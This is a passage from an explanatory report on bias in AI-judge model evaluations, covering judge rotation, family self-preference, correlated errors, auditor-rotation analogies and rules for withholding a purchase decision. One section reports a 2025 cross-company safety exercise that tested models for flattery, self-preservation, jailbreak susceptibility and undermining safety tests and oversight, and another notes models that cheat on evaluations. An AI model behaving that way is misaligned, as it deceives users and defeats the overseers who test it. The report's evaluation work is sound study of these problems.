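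| Random judge | Five answers, each with a judge drawn at random | $(\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\gamma^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/(nB)$ | 0.0067 |
| Round-robin | Five answers, each with a different judge | $(\sigma_\beta^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2)/(nB)$ | 0.0044 |

Using the full panel cancels the judges' γs, but the evaluator sees only one answer per question, so the result depends on how that one answer happened to turn out. Random assignment gets five answers, but it may pick one judge three times and another not at all, so some of the γs remain. The round-robin gets five answers and uses each judge once. On this measure, it beats random assignment by σ²ᵧ/(*nB*) and the full panel by (*P* − 1)σ²ᵦ/(*nB*). Neither quantity can be negative, so the round-robin is never worse than either.

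But the measure counts only judge calls, and the round-robin needs five answers where the full panel needs one. In MindEval, the second test that Zhu and colleagues used, each answer is a ten-turn counselling session with a simulated patient. Having five judges read one session may well cost less than producing five sessions. The full panel also loses little there, because the models' performance varied much less from one attempt to the next.

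The supplier plans to collect one answer per question from each candidate, so it has to rotate the judges from question to question. Each of the five judges grades 80 of the 400 questions. The supplier should shuffle the questions first, because if its file repeats the same five topics in the same order, one judge will grade every question about moving house.

### The round-robin against a single judge

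Zhu and colleagues drew 5,000 random samples from their MT-Bench scores to see how often each strategy would produce the same winner as the full data.

| Who grades | Wrong winner with 5 calls per question | Wrong winner with 50 calls |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges for each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
| Judges in turn | 20% | 0.2% |

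Extra calls did not improve the single judge's results. When Qwen was the only judge and scored one answer per question from each model, it gave itself 8.02 and tied with Gemini for first place, though the panel ranked it last with 7.13. Zhu and colleagues consider this consistent with self-preference. Qwen may also be a weak judge, since it scored all five models between 7.87 and 8.02, while Claude's scores for them ranged from 5.99 to 8.68. When Qwen judged all ten of each model's answers to every question, Gemini alone came first.

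"Wrong" here means different from the panel. The top two models were only 0.03 points apart, so many of the errors would make almost no difference to a buyer. On MindEval, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a clear lead, a single judge picked a different winner 20% of the time, while the other three methods never did when they used at least five calls.

### What remains of a family bonus

Rotating judges can't remove a bias that all five share, such as a preference for bullet points, because γ compares each judge only with the panel.

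A judge's preference for its own family also remains, though diluted. Suppose the supplier has three judges, from families A, B and C, and adds a candidate D, whose developer has no judge on the panel. Each judge gives its own family 6 extra points out of 100, within the range of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points that Awuni and colleagues measured in pairwise grading. A and B each have a true quality of 80, and D has 81. The judge from family A scores every candidate 4 points too high, and the other two each score 2 points too low.

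| | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge from family A | 90 | 84 | 85 |
| Judge from family B | 78 | 84 | 79 |
| Judge from family C | 78 | 78 | 79 |
| Average with rotation or a full panel | 82 | 82 | 81 |
| Average with recusal | 78 | 81 | 81 |
| Average with recusal and leniency subtracted | 80 | 80 | 81 |

With rotation, A and B each get a judge that favors them on a third of the questions, which adds 2 points to each score. The comparison between A and B is fair, but D gets no bonus and drops from first place to last. Adding three judges from unrelated families would halve the bonus to 1 point, which would still erase D's lead.

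Recusal removes the bonus entirely. But the lenient judge then still grades B and no longer grades A, so B appears 3 points better than A when they are equal. The supplier can correct this using D, which all three judges may grade. Their scores of 85, 79 and 79 average 81, so their leniency is +4, −2 and −2. Subtracting each judge's leniency from the scores it gives restores the right order.

That correction depends heavily on D's scores. Suppose the judge from family A is biased against D's style and gives it 82 instead of 85. The judge's estimated leniency is then +2, and the corrected scores are 79 for A, 80.5 for B and 80 for D, so B wins. The supplier should therefore estimate leniency from several unrelated models, including ones it doesn't intend to buy.

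The MT-Bench scores show the same problem in real data. When scores from each model's own judge are excluded, Gemini's average falls from 8.75 to 8.47, while GPT-5.2's barely changes, at 8.73. GPT-5.2 then appears to lead by about a quarter of a point, but only because its average still includes scores from Gemini, the most lenient judge on the panel. The three judges related to neither model all scored Gemini higher, by 0.16 on average.

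Leniency figures from one test can't be applied to another. Gemini was the most lenient judge on MT-Bench but one of the harshest on MindEval.

### Removing a related judge from a finished ranking

*DistressBench* shows how an evaluator can check a leaderboard after the models have been scored. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest on the benchmark's test of crisis support, at 0.884, and the most lenient of the three judges was also a Meta model. The researchers rescored each model without the judge made by that model's developer.

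The panel normally decides each criterion by majority, but when one judge is removed, the remaining two must both agree to give a model credit. Scores therefore fall whether or not the missing judge was biased. The researchers measured this effect on the 14 models that had no related judge on the panel. Their scores fell by 0.076 without the Meta judge, 0.061 without the Anthropic judge and 0.023 without the Google judge.

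Muse Spark 1.2's score fell by 0.069 when the Meta judge was removed, slightly less than an unrelated model's would have, so there was no sign that the judge favoured a model from its own family. Comparing every model with the average fall of 0.053 would have wrongly suggested that it did, because the difference came from leniency alone. A second panel, which shared no judges with the first, gave scores 0.045 lower on average but almost exactly the same ranking.

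Recusal is simpler with pairwise grading because there are no differences in judges' leniency to correct. But a comparison between two models then has to exclude judges from either model's family. If the candidates come from OpenAI and Google, the supplier loses two of its best sources of judges.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

If two judges are each wrong on 30% of questions, both will be wrong on 9% of them if their errors are unrelated, and on about 17% if their errors have a correlation of 0.39.

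That is the average correlation that Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found among nine judges from seven model families. The judges read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The reference answer was the majority verdict of 100 people. A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation φ̄ into the number of independent votes that *k* judges are worth:

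$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\varphi}$$

For nine judges, this gives the equivalent of 2.2 independent votes. The first five judges provide 90% of that, and adding more similar judges could not raise the total above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of the pairs. In a simulation of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates, the majority was right on about 94%. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two similar collections the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs, and 9% of those verdicts were wrong.

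Choosing judges from different families helped very little. Judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike. More sophisticated ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

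Ambiguity in many of these sentence pairs explains part of the correlation, since a judge may count as wrong for choosing a reasonable minority reading. Ten people, treated the same way, were equivalent to only 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across the three collections. But the nine models were equivalent to just 2.7 votes even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, and to 2.0 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two answers and the correct choice is known.

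*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports similar results for ten open-weight judges, which together were worth 3.5 independent votes on RewardBench and 2.9 on a collection about safety. It gives more support to mixing model families, because two Qwen judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. In *RoPoLL* (2026), which drew on a pool of 13 judges, enlarging the panel helped little beyond about three judges.

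Panels still do better than a judge picked at random. Kohli points out that the best-known result in their favour, from Pat Verga and colleagues, compared panels with the average judge, not the best one. A buyer can't tell which judge is best without some correct answers. The supplier's 400 human-graded answers per candidate would help identify the best judge, although that judge might be a model related to A.

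None of these correlations measures favouritism towards a candidate. If every judge misreads questions about estimated bills, and A and B are equally good at them, the shared error makes the grades less accurate but leaves the comparison fair. A shared error biases the comparison if, for example, all the judges accept a wrong tariff when the answer sounds confident, and A sounds more confident than B. A panel of five would then favour A unanimously, and only the human check of undisputed verdicts would reveal the error.

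A sensible compromise is to have all five judges grade 100 of the supplier's 400 questions and rotate them through the other 300. That takes 1,600 verdicts instead of 4,000. The supplier can use the first 100 questions to check how lenient each judge is, whether it favours a related model, and how closely its errors match the others'. It can then drop or correct a judge before relying on the remaining verdicts. The supplier's selection policy should include the rule for dropping judges.

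### Two developers that tested each other

All the judges in the supplier's test use the supplier's questions, rubric and harness. Those choices shift the result just as a judge's bias does. Suppose the choices of different evaluating organisations typically shift the gap between A and B by 2 points. A single organisation's result has that error whether it asks 400 questions or 40,000. Averaging in the result of a second organisation that made its choices independently would reduce the error to about 1.4 points, but if the second organisation copied the first one's prompts, much of the error would remain.

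OpenAI and Anthropic tried an exchange of this kind in the summer of 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic tested OpenAI's public models for flattery of users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests and oversight. OpenAI (2025) ran its internal safety tests on Anthropic's models, and the two companies published their findings on the same day in August. According to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the exercise covered OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both companies relaxed some external safeguards for the tests.

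VentureBeat reports that both companies found that reasoning models such as o3, o4-mini and Claude 4 resisted jailbreaks, and that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. Their agreement is more convincing than either company's finding alone, because they are competitors and used different tests.

But each company used its own tests, so the exercise was not a replication. When their reports differ, the cause could be the models, the tests or the testers. To separate these causes, both companies would have to run both sets of tests on all the models. Their incentives are also hard to judge. A company gains if its rival looks unsafe, but it may hold back if the rival is about to publish a report on the company's own models. The results were also already dated when they came out, because OpenAI had released GPT-5 by then.

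### Political even-handedness with a competitor's grader

Anthropic used a competitor's model differently, to check its own grading. Since February 2025, Anthropic has tested its models for political bias with pairs of prompts that ask for help on the same topic from opposing political sides. A grader compares the two replies. The evaluation also covers how well a model engages with opposing views and how often it refuses to answer, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

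Anthropic used its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 to grade its models and others for even-handedness, so a buyer would be right to worry about family preference. As a check, Anthropic had OpenAI's GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts. In the notes published with its test code, Anthropic reports that Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the even-handedness verdicts, and with Claude Opus 4.1, another Anthropic model, on 94%. In a similar comparison with human graders, agreement was only 85%.

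The competitor's model agreed with Sonnet almost as often as a model from Sonnet's own family did, which is some evidence against a large family effect. The 92% agreement is less impressive if most replies pass. If both graders passed 90% of the pairs, Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only 0.56. The lower human figure doesn't show that the models are better graders, since they may agree because they make the same mistakes.

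Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the graders' results differed most for Meta's Llama 4. When staff read the replies, they found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Claude's stricter reading seems reasonable, since a model that writes an essay for one side and a polite acknowledgement for the other is not treating them alike. But family bias would also produce a difference between graders that falls mainly on one developer's model, and the staff who investigated it worked for one of the competing developers. An outside reviewer could have settled the question by reading the same replies without the models' names.

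When Claude was the grader, Anthropic could read the probability it assigned to each verdict and choose a cut-off, whereas GPT-5 gave only its verdict. Anthropic kept the cut-off at 50% for even-handedness but lowered it to 10% for opposing perspectives so that Claude's verdicts would match GPT-5's as closely as possible. The graders' agreement on opposing perspectives therefore partly results from this adjustment.

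Comparing two graders' verdicts can't check the choice of topics or the definition of bias, because both graders use the same prompts and rubric. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias. A month earlier, OpenAI had used its own test and reported that GPT-5 was less politically biased than its previous models. A buyer would learn more from running each company's test on the other's models than from adding another grader to either test.

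### Rotating financial auditors

Rotating evaluators has a much longer history in company auditing. A company pays an outside auditor to check its accounts, and regulators have worried for decades that an auditor who stays too long will go easy on the client. Some countries require a change of the partner in charge, some a change of audit firm, and some both. The United States has limited partners to five years since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of Enron, but doesn't require companies to change audit firms. Since 2016, the European Union has required listed companies, banks and insurers to change the partner after at most seven years and the audit firm after at most ten.

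The arguments for and against mandatory auditor rotation are similar everywhere. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, explains that supporters expect a new auditor to notice what the old one had stopped questioning, and to be less friendly with the managers and less dependent on their fees. An auditor may also take more care in its last year if it knows a successor will examine its work. Opponents reply that a new auditor doesn't understand the business yet and may miss serious errors. An auditor also has less reason to learn about the business if it knows it must leave soon.

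The evidence doesn't clearly favour either side. Florio reviewed 128 studies published between 2000 and 2022. Until 2015, about as many found rotation harmful as beneficial, and since then slightly more have found a benefit, at least in Europe, Australasia and the Middle East. The results depend on the country, the kind of rotation and the method of study. Most of the research measures audit quality, and very little directly examines independence, the main benefit that supporters claim.

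American research on partner rotation is less favourable. CPA Practice Advisor (2020) describes studies in two accounting journals that found no significant decline in reporting quality over a partner's five years, and little or no sign that a new partner improved it. One found some evidence that quality fell when a new partner took over, perhaps because knowledge of the client was lost. These studies can't show whether rotation is unnecessary, though, because the law already barred partners from staying longer than five years.

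### How far the comparison with auditors holds

The comparison with auditor rotation mostly fails for LLM judges. A judge's preference for its own model family comes from its training and doesn't change over time, so rotation has no growing relationship to interrupt. The supplier also loses no knowledge when it switches judges, because it can give the new one the same rubric and price list, and it can bring the old one back the next day. Rotating judges works by averaging their biases within one test, which replacing an auditor after ten years can't do because only one firm checks the accounts in any year.

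The comparison with auditors holds better for organisations that test AI models. An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees, or has staff embedded in its offices, faces the same pressures as an auditor. Like an auditor, it also learns about its client, including how the developer's models tend to cheat and which tools they need to perform well. A replacement would have to learn this again, and might report no problems because it didn't know where to look.

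The timing of a rotation matters in AI evaluation because buyers compare models with one another. If one organisation tests model A in March and its successor tests model B in September, a difference in strictness between the two organisations will look like a difference between the models. Whoever rotates evaluators should therefore do so only between comparisons. The outgoing and incoming organisations should also test at least one model in common, so that readers can link the old scores to the new.

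Two organisations can test identical copies of an AI model in the same week without interfering with each other, an advantage over auditing company accounts. Replication can therefore provide a fresh view without losing the knowledge of the evaluator already familiar with the model. It still requires two qualified organisations with access. If only a few have access, rotation may just pass the work among them, as opponents of auditor rotation say happens when large companies switch between Big Four firms.

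The supplier can get some of the benefit of a successor's scrutiny at little cost by telling the contractor who grades its 400 questions that another will regrade 40 of them, without saying which. If the first contractor has favoured A on 40 questions, there is a 99% chance that the second will see at least one of them. Honest experts often disagree, so a single odd verdict proves little, and the supplier should check whether the second contractor's changes mostly help B.

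## Holding back a decision when bias cannot be ruled out

Suppose the second contractor regrades 40 of the supplier's 400 questions and changes four verdicts, two from A to B and two from B to A. A check this small can easily miss a large bias, though the supplier might report that it found none. If the contractors disagree on a tenth of the verdicts, regrading 40 questions measures the first contractor's bias only to within about 10 percentage points. If A won 60% of the comparisons, 10 points more than an even split, bias could account for almost all of its lead.

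Under a blocking rule, the supplier selects a model only if the evidence shows that evaluator bias is too small to change the choice. Otherwise, the supplier records a blocker that states the reason and the evidence needed, and selects no model until someone produces that evidence.

A check for bias can produce three findings, only one of which warrants blocking the decision. The figures below assume the second contractor's verdicts are correct.

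| Finding | What the second contractor changes | Bias towards A (95% interval) | What the supplier does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias excluded within a stated margin | 40 of 400 verdicts, 20 in each direction | −3.1 to +3.1 points | Buys A, whose lead is too large for bias and chance to explain |
| Bias measured and corrected | 40 of 400 verdicts, 32 of them from A to B | +3.0 to +9.0 points | Subtracts 6 points, which leaves A ahead by 4, and treats the models as tied |
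| Bias not excluded | 4 of 40 verdicts, 2 in each direction | −9.8 to +9.8 points | Selects nothing yet and records a blocker |

The estimated bias is zero in both the first and last rows, so "no bias was found" describes them equally well. But the first check rules out a bias of 4 points, while the last can't rule out one of 9. A supplier that claims to have excluded bias therefore has to say how large a bias it has excluded.

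### How large a lead has to be

The supplier can turn the rule into a test by accepting a lead only if

$$L > B_{\max} + 1.96\,\mathrm{SE}$$

Here *L* is how far the leader's share of wins exceeds 50%, *B* is the largest plausible bias in the leader's favour, and SE is the standard error from using a limited number of questions. With 400 questions, SE is about 2.5 points, so the last term is 4.9. In the table's first row, A needs a lead of 8.0 points and has 10. In the last row, it needs 14.7. Adding the two terms is cautious, because a lead that large would be misleading only if the bias and the luck of the questions were both near their worst.

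If the supplier hasn't checked its own grader, it has to take the bound from published research. The rule requires a plausible maximum, so for a judge from A's family the bound should be higher than the 6.7-point average family lift that Awuni and colleagues measured. For Gemma, the family with the largest lift, the 95% interval reaches 11.1 points. The average lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points when the researchers varied how they treated ties, where the prompts came from and how large the judges were.

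| Who grades | Questions | Largest plausible bias | Sampling margin | Share of wins A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A judge from A's family | 400 | 11.1 points | 4.9 points | 66.0% |
| The same judge | 10,000 | 11.1 points | 1.0 point | 62.1% |
| Human reviewers who don't know which model is which | 400 | 2 points | 4.9 points | 56.9% |

Model A's 60% share meets the requirement only when the human reviewers are the judges. Asking 25 times as many questions lowers the required share by 4 points, while replacing the judge lowers it by 9. The 2-point allowance for the reviewers' own tastes and the use of 11.1 rather than 23.1 are both judgements. Using 23.1 would raise the requirement for the related judge to 78%. The supplier should write both chosen figures into its selection policy before anyone knows which model is ahead.

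A possible bias is a reason to hold back the decision only if it would help the leading model. If B had won with a judge from A's family, the judge's preference would probably have worked against B. B's lead would then have to exceed only the sampling margin plus a small allowance, because some judges underrate their own family.

Awuni and colleagues compare their 6.7-point figure with the gaps on AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard where an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. In the top ten on 7 May 2026, the median gap between adjacent models was 1.09 points, and eight of the nine gaps were smaller than 6.7. If a bias of that size favoured the higher model in every pair, a buyer who followed the rule would have to withhold at least eight of the nine choices.

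This comparison suggests that a buyer shouldn't choose between two models on a one-point lead if the judge comes from the leader's family. It doesn't show that any AlpacaEval rank is wrong. A judge's family preference affects the gap between two neighbouring models mainly when the judge is related to only one of them. The 6.7 points also come from different judges and measure a different quantity from AlpacaEval's win rate, which is why Awuni and colleagues call this "only a scale comparison".

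Their panel experiment is more direct evidence that related judges can change results. A panel with one judge related to one candidate gave a different outcome from a balanced panel of all four families for 18.5% of answer pairs. Many of those changes could cancel out over a whole test, so the share of final choices that would change may be much smaller.

### What a bias-bounded judge guarantees

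*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) proposes a way to bound a judge's bias with a mathematical guarantee. The judge first scores a fixed batch of answers. A program then makes changes that shouldn't affect the scores, such as reformatting an answer without altering its content, and the judge scores the batch again. The judge's sensitivity, Δ, is the typical size (root mean square) of the resulting change in scores.

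A method *M* of producing scores is "average bias-bounded" if

$$\Pr\big(\lVert M(D) - M(D') \rVert > \tau\big) \le \delta$$

*D* is the original batch and *D′* is a randomly altered version of it. The double bars measure the distance between the two lists of scores, τ is the largest acceptable distance, and δ is the permitted chance of exceeding it. The procedure gives a certificate only if

$$\tau > \Delta\sqrt{2/\delta}$$

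With δ at 1%, the square root is about 14, so the sensitivity must be less than a fourteenth of the tolerance. If the judge passes, the procedure adds a little random noise to the judge's scores and releases them.

Adding noise doesn't make the certificate easier to get, because the noise doesn't appear in this condition and the theorem holds for any amount up to a maximum. An unsteady judge is helped to pass by another step, which pulls all the scores towards a central value. Suppose, for simplicity, that the list has one score per model, A leads B by 0.6, and the judge's sensitivity is 0.07. The smallest tolerance the judge can meet is 0.99, so it fails at a tolerance of 0.5. If the supplier shrinks every score's distance from the centre to 40% of what it was, the sensitivity falls to 0.028 and the smallest tolerance the judge can meet falls to 0.40, so it passes. But A's lead also shrinks,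 to 0.24. The lead is still about 60% of the smallest tolerance the judge can meet, so the supplier is no closer to knowing whether A is better.

Feuer and colleagues tested the method with four judges, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard-Auto. The adjusted scores had a correlation of 61% to 99% with the original rankings. The method therefore preserves most of the original order, but it would also preserve any effect on that order from a judge's preference for its own model family. The abstract gives the tolerance as 0.5, while the experimental settings give it as 0.05, which would make the guarantee ten times stricter.

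The guarantee covers the average effect of the chosen changes on one batch of answers, so a new set of questions needs a new certificate. The guarantee may not cover a larger bias that nobody measured. The procedure estimates the sensitivity from a limited number of altered batches, so the estimate may be too low. Feuer and colleagues do not claim that the scores are accurate.

They tested formatting and how well the judge's overall verdict follows from its scores on separate criteria, but not family preference. Their formal definition also covers changes to only one answer at a time, whereas a judge that favors A's style may score all 400 of A's answers higher. The supplier could test for this by having an unrelated model rewrite every answer without changing the facts and checking whether A's lead shrinks.

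Feuer and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one, Trust or Escalate, which is closer to a blocking rule. When confidence is low, its judge either gives no verdict or passes the answers to a stronger judge. The method guarantees a minimum rate of agreement with people on the verdicts the judges give, but it needs human grades to set the confidence threshold. A supplier using it would have to check which questions the judges skipped. If they skipped most of the difficult tariff questions, where B is strongest, the remaining verdicts could agree well with people and still favour A.

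### Similar rules outside AI

Financial auditors have a formal way to decline to give a conclusion. Under the international auditing standard ISA 705, an auditor who can't get enough evidence issues a disclaimer of opinion if undetected errors could be both material and pervasive. If the possible errors are material but confined to part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion instead. A disclaimer leaves open whether the accounts are wrong, and an auditor who finds that they are gives an adverse opinion. The supplier can likewise separate a doubt that might affect only one criterion, such as the judge's grading of tone, from a doubt about the judge itself, which could affect the whole comparison.

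The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 requires testing laboratories to keep looking for risks to their impartiality and to be able to show how they remove or minimise each one. A client doesn't have to prove that a result was biased. If the same duty applied to companies that rank AI models and sell training data to the models' developers, they would have to explain how they keep the two businesses apart.

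Under the US Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), the contracting officer must award the contract to the apparent winner unless there is a conflict of interest that cannot be avoided or mitigated. Before withholding the award, the officer must tell the company why and give it a reasonable chance to respond. The agency can also waive the rules in the government's interest, but the request must be in writing and describe the extent of the conflict. Any restriction on a contractor's future work must end on a specific date or at an identifiable event.

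Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul* lists three kinds of organisational conflict recognised in case law: unequal access to information, impaired objectivity and biased ground rules. All three can arise when a company chooses an AI model. The developer of one candidate might have seen the test questions, a judge model from the same family as that candidate might grade the answers, or a consultant who works for the developer might write the rubric. The US Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) also forbids agencies to hire a contractor to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, without safeguards for objectivity. A buyer who lets a model judge itself against a rival creates much the same conflict.

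The overhaul of federal procurement has so far kept these duties. The GSA, a central purchasing agency, tells its staff to follow the overhauled Part 9 instead of the codified one. Schwabe's *Part 9* (2025), a marked-up comparison of the two, shows that the conflict rules are almost the same, with "must" replacing "shall". The government had proposed a fuller rewrite in the Federal Register (2025), but the Department of Commerce says the overhaul leaves that rewrite to later policy.

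If the winning bidder for a major weapons programme can't mitigate a conflict of interest, the US defence department requires the contracting officer to resolve it another way, choose another bidder or request a waiver. The department also warns against restrictions that needlessly reduce the number of bidders. A rule that blocks decisions about AI models needs similar alternatives, because a supplier whose only option is to wait may be held up too long.

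Some AI evaluators apply parts of such a rule. Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, ARC Prize keeps staff with an interest in a developer out of decisions about that developer's models, and METR declined to call any of its three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust. None of these practices stops a buyer from choosing a model while the doubt remains, as a full blocking rule would.

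### Whether the supplier should wait

The argument for blocking has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The supplier would buy the leading model because the test suggests that it is better.
2. The test doesn't justify that choice if bias and chance could have produced the whole lead.
3. Sometimes the supplier can't rule this out.
4. The supplier should then wait until it can.

The second premise is slightly too strong, because a doubtful lead is still weak evidence. If A wins 60% of comparisons judged by a model from its own family, A is more likely to be the better model than if it had won 45%. The supplier might reasonably act on weak evidence if the choice is easy to reverse. The conclusion also assumes that waiting is better than choosing, which the premises don't support.

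The rule blocks a selection only when a plausible bias could overturn the lead, so selections remain possible even though nobody can exclude bias completely. If A won 80% of the comparisons, its 30-point lead over an even split would pass even with a bias bound of 23.1 points. Narrower leads will often fail, including some that reflect real differences. Lu and colleagues' method of declaring ties had a similar drawback.

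The reply works less well for biases that nobody has thought of, because the supplier can't put a limit on the size of a bias it hasn't measured. The supplier should therefore hold back a decision only when it suspects a specific bias, has a reason to expect that bias in this comparison, and has a test that could settle the matter. "The judge may have unknown biases" would never be a valid reason to hold back, since no evidence could rule it out. The supplier accepts some risk of undiscovered bias so that it can buy a model.

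Delay is a more serious problem, because it favours the model already in use. Suppose the supplier currently uses A. B leads in the test, but doubt about the grader leaves only a 70% chance that B is better. Switching would save £10,000 a month if B is better and cost an extra £10,000 a month if it isn't. The table ignores the costs of further testing and of changing models, and assumes that the evidence settles the question when it arrives.

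| What the supplier does | Average gain over 12 months |
|---|---|
| Buys B now and can't switch back | £48,000 |
| Keeps A for one month, then chooses on the new evidence | £77,000 |
| Keeps A for six months, then chooses | £42,000 |
| Uses B on monthly terms for one month, then chooses | £81,000 |

A short wait is worthwhile if the supplier would otherwise have to commit to B for the year. Once the wait passes a little over five months, the supplier would have done better to take the risk at the start, so it can use that break-even point to set an expiry date for the hold. If monthly contracts are available and switching is cheap, it should use B while it investigates the possible bias.

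Blocking a decision can also have the same result as accepting a biased one. If model A is in use and a judge related to A ranks it higher, blocking the decision leaves A in place, just as the biased verdict would have. The supplier therefore has to decide which model to use in the meantime and justify that choice separately.

A rival can exploit the rule too. A's developer earns £16,000 for every month that A stays in use, so it has a reason to question each new result. The supplier can limit this by accepting objections about the judge, rubric and questions while developers are commenting on the draft policy. After the test, it would consider only objections based on facts the developer couldn't have known earlier. It could also charge the objector for the extra grading and refund the charge if the objection succeeds, though a small developer might be unable to afford a justified complaint.

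The project manager can stall in the same way if she looks for problems with the grader only when B wins. The policy should therefore require the supplier to finish checking the grader before she sees the totals.

### A sample record

Suppose the supplier already uses model A, and A wins 60% of the 400 comparisons. The supplier then learns that the judge is from the same model family as A. The supplier's record might read as follows.

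| Entry | What the supplier writes on 20 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Suspected bias | The judge is related to A and may have raised A's share of wins by up to 11.1 points. |
| Affected comparison | A's 60% against B's 40% for answer quality. A needs 66.0% with this judge. The cost figures don't depend on the judge. |
| Evidence that would clear it | Two reviewers with no connection to either developer grade the same 400 pairs without the models' names. Buy whichever model wins at least 57%. If neither does, treat them as tied and buy the cheaper one, B. |
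| Person responsible | The operations director, who took no part in the grading. |
| Expiry date | 18 December 2026. If the evidence is still missing, treat the models as tied and buy B. |
| Interim choice | Keep A on monthly terms, because it is already working, and sign no longer contract. |

The review should take about 53 hours of grading, so four weeks is realistic if the director finds the reviewers quickly. The record lists what would follow from each result, so nobody can order a third review because they dislike the second. It also shows that the reason for keeping A for now is not that A won.

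The expiry rule gives B's developer a reason to delay the review, since B wins if the reviewers finish late. A's developer gains from delay only until 18 December. Neither company should choose the reviewers or control their access to the answers. The director should extend the deadline only if a developer causes the delay. For example, if B's developer withholds permission for the review, the supplier could keep A on monthly terms until the reviewers finish.
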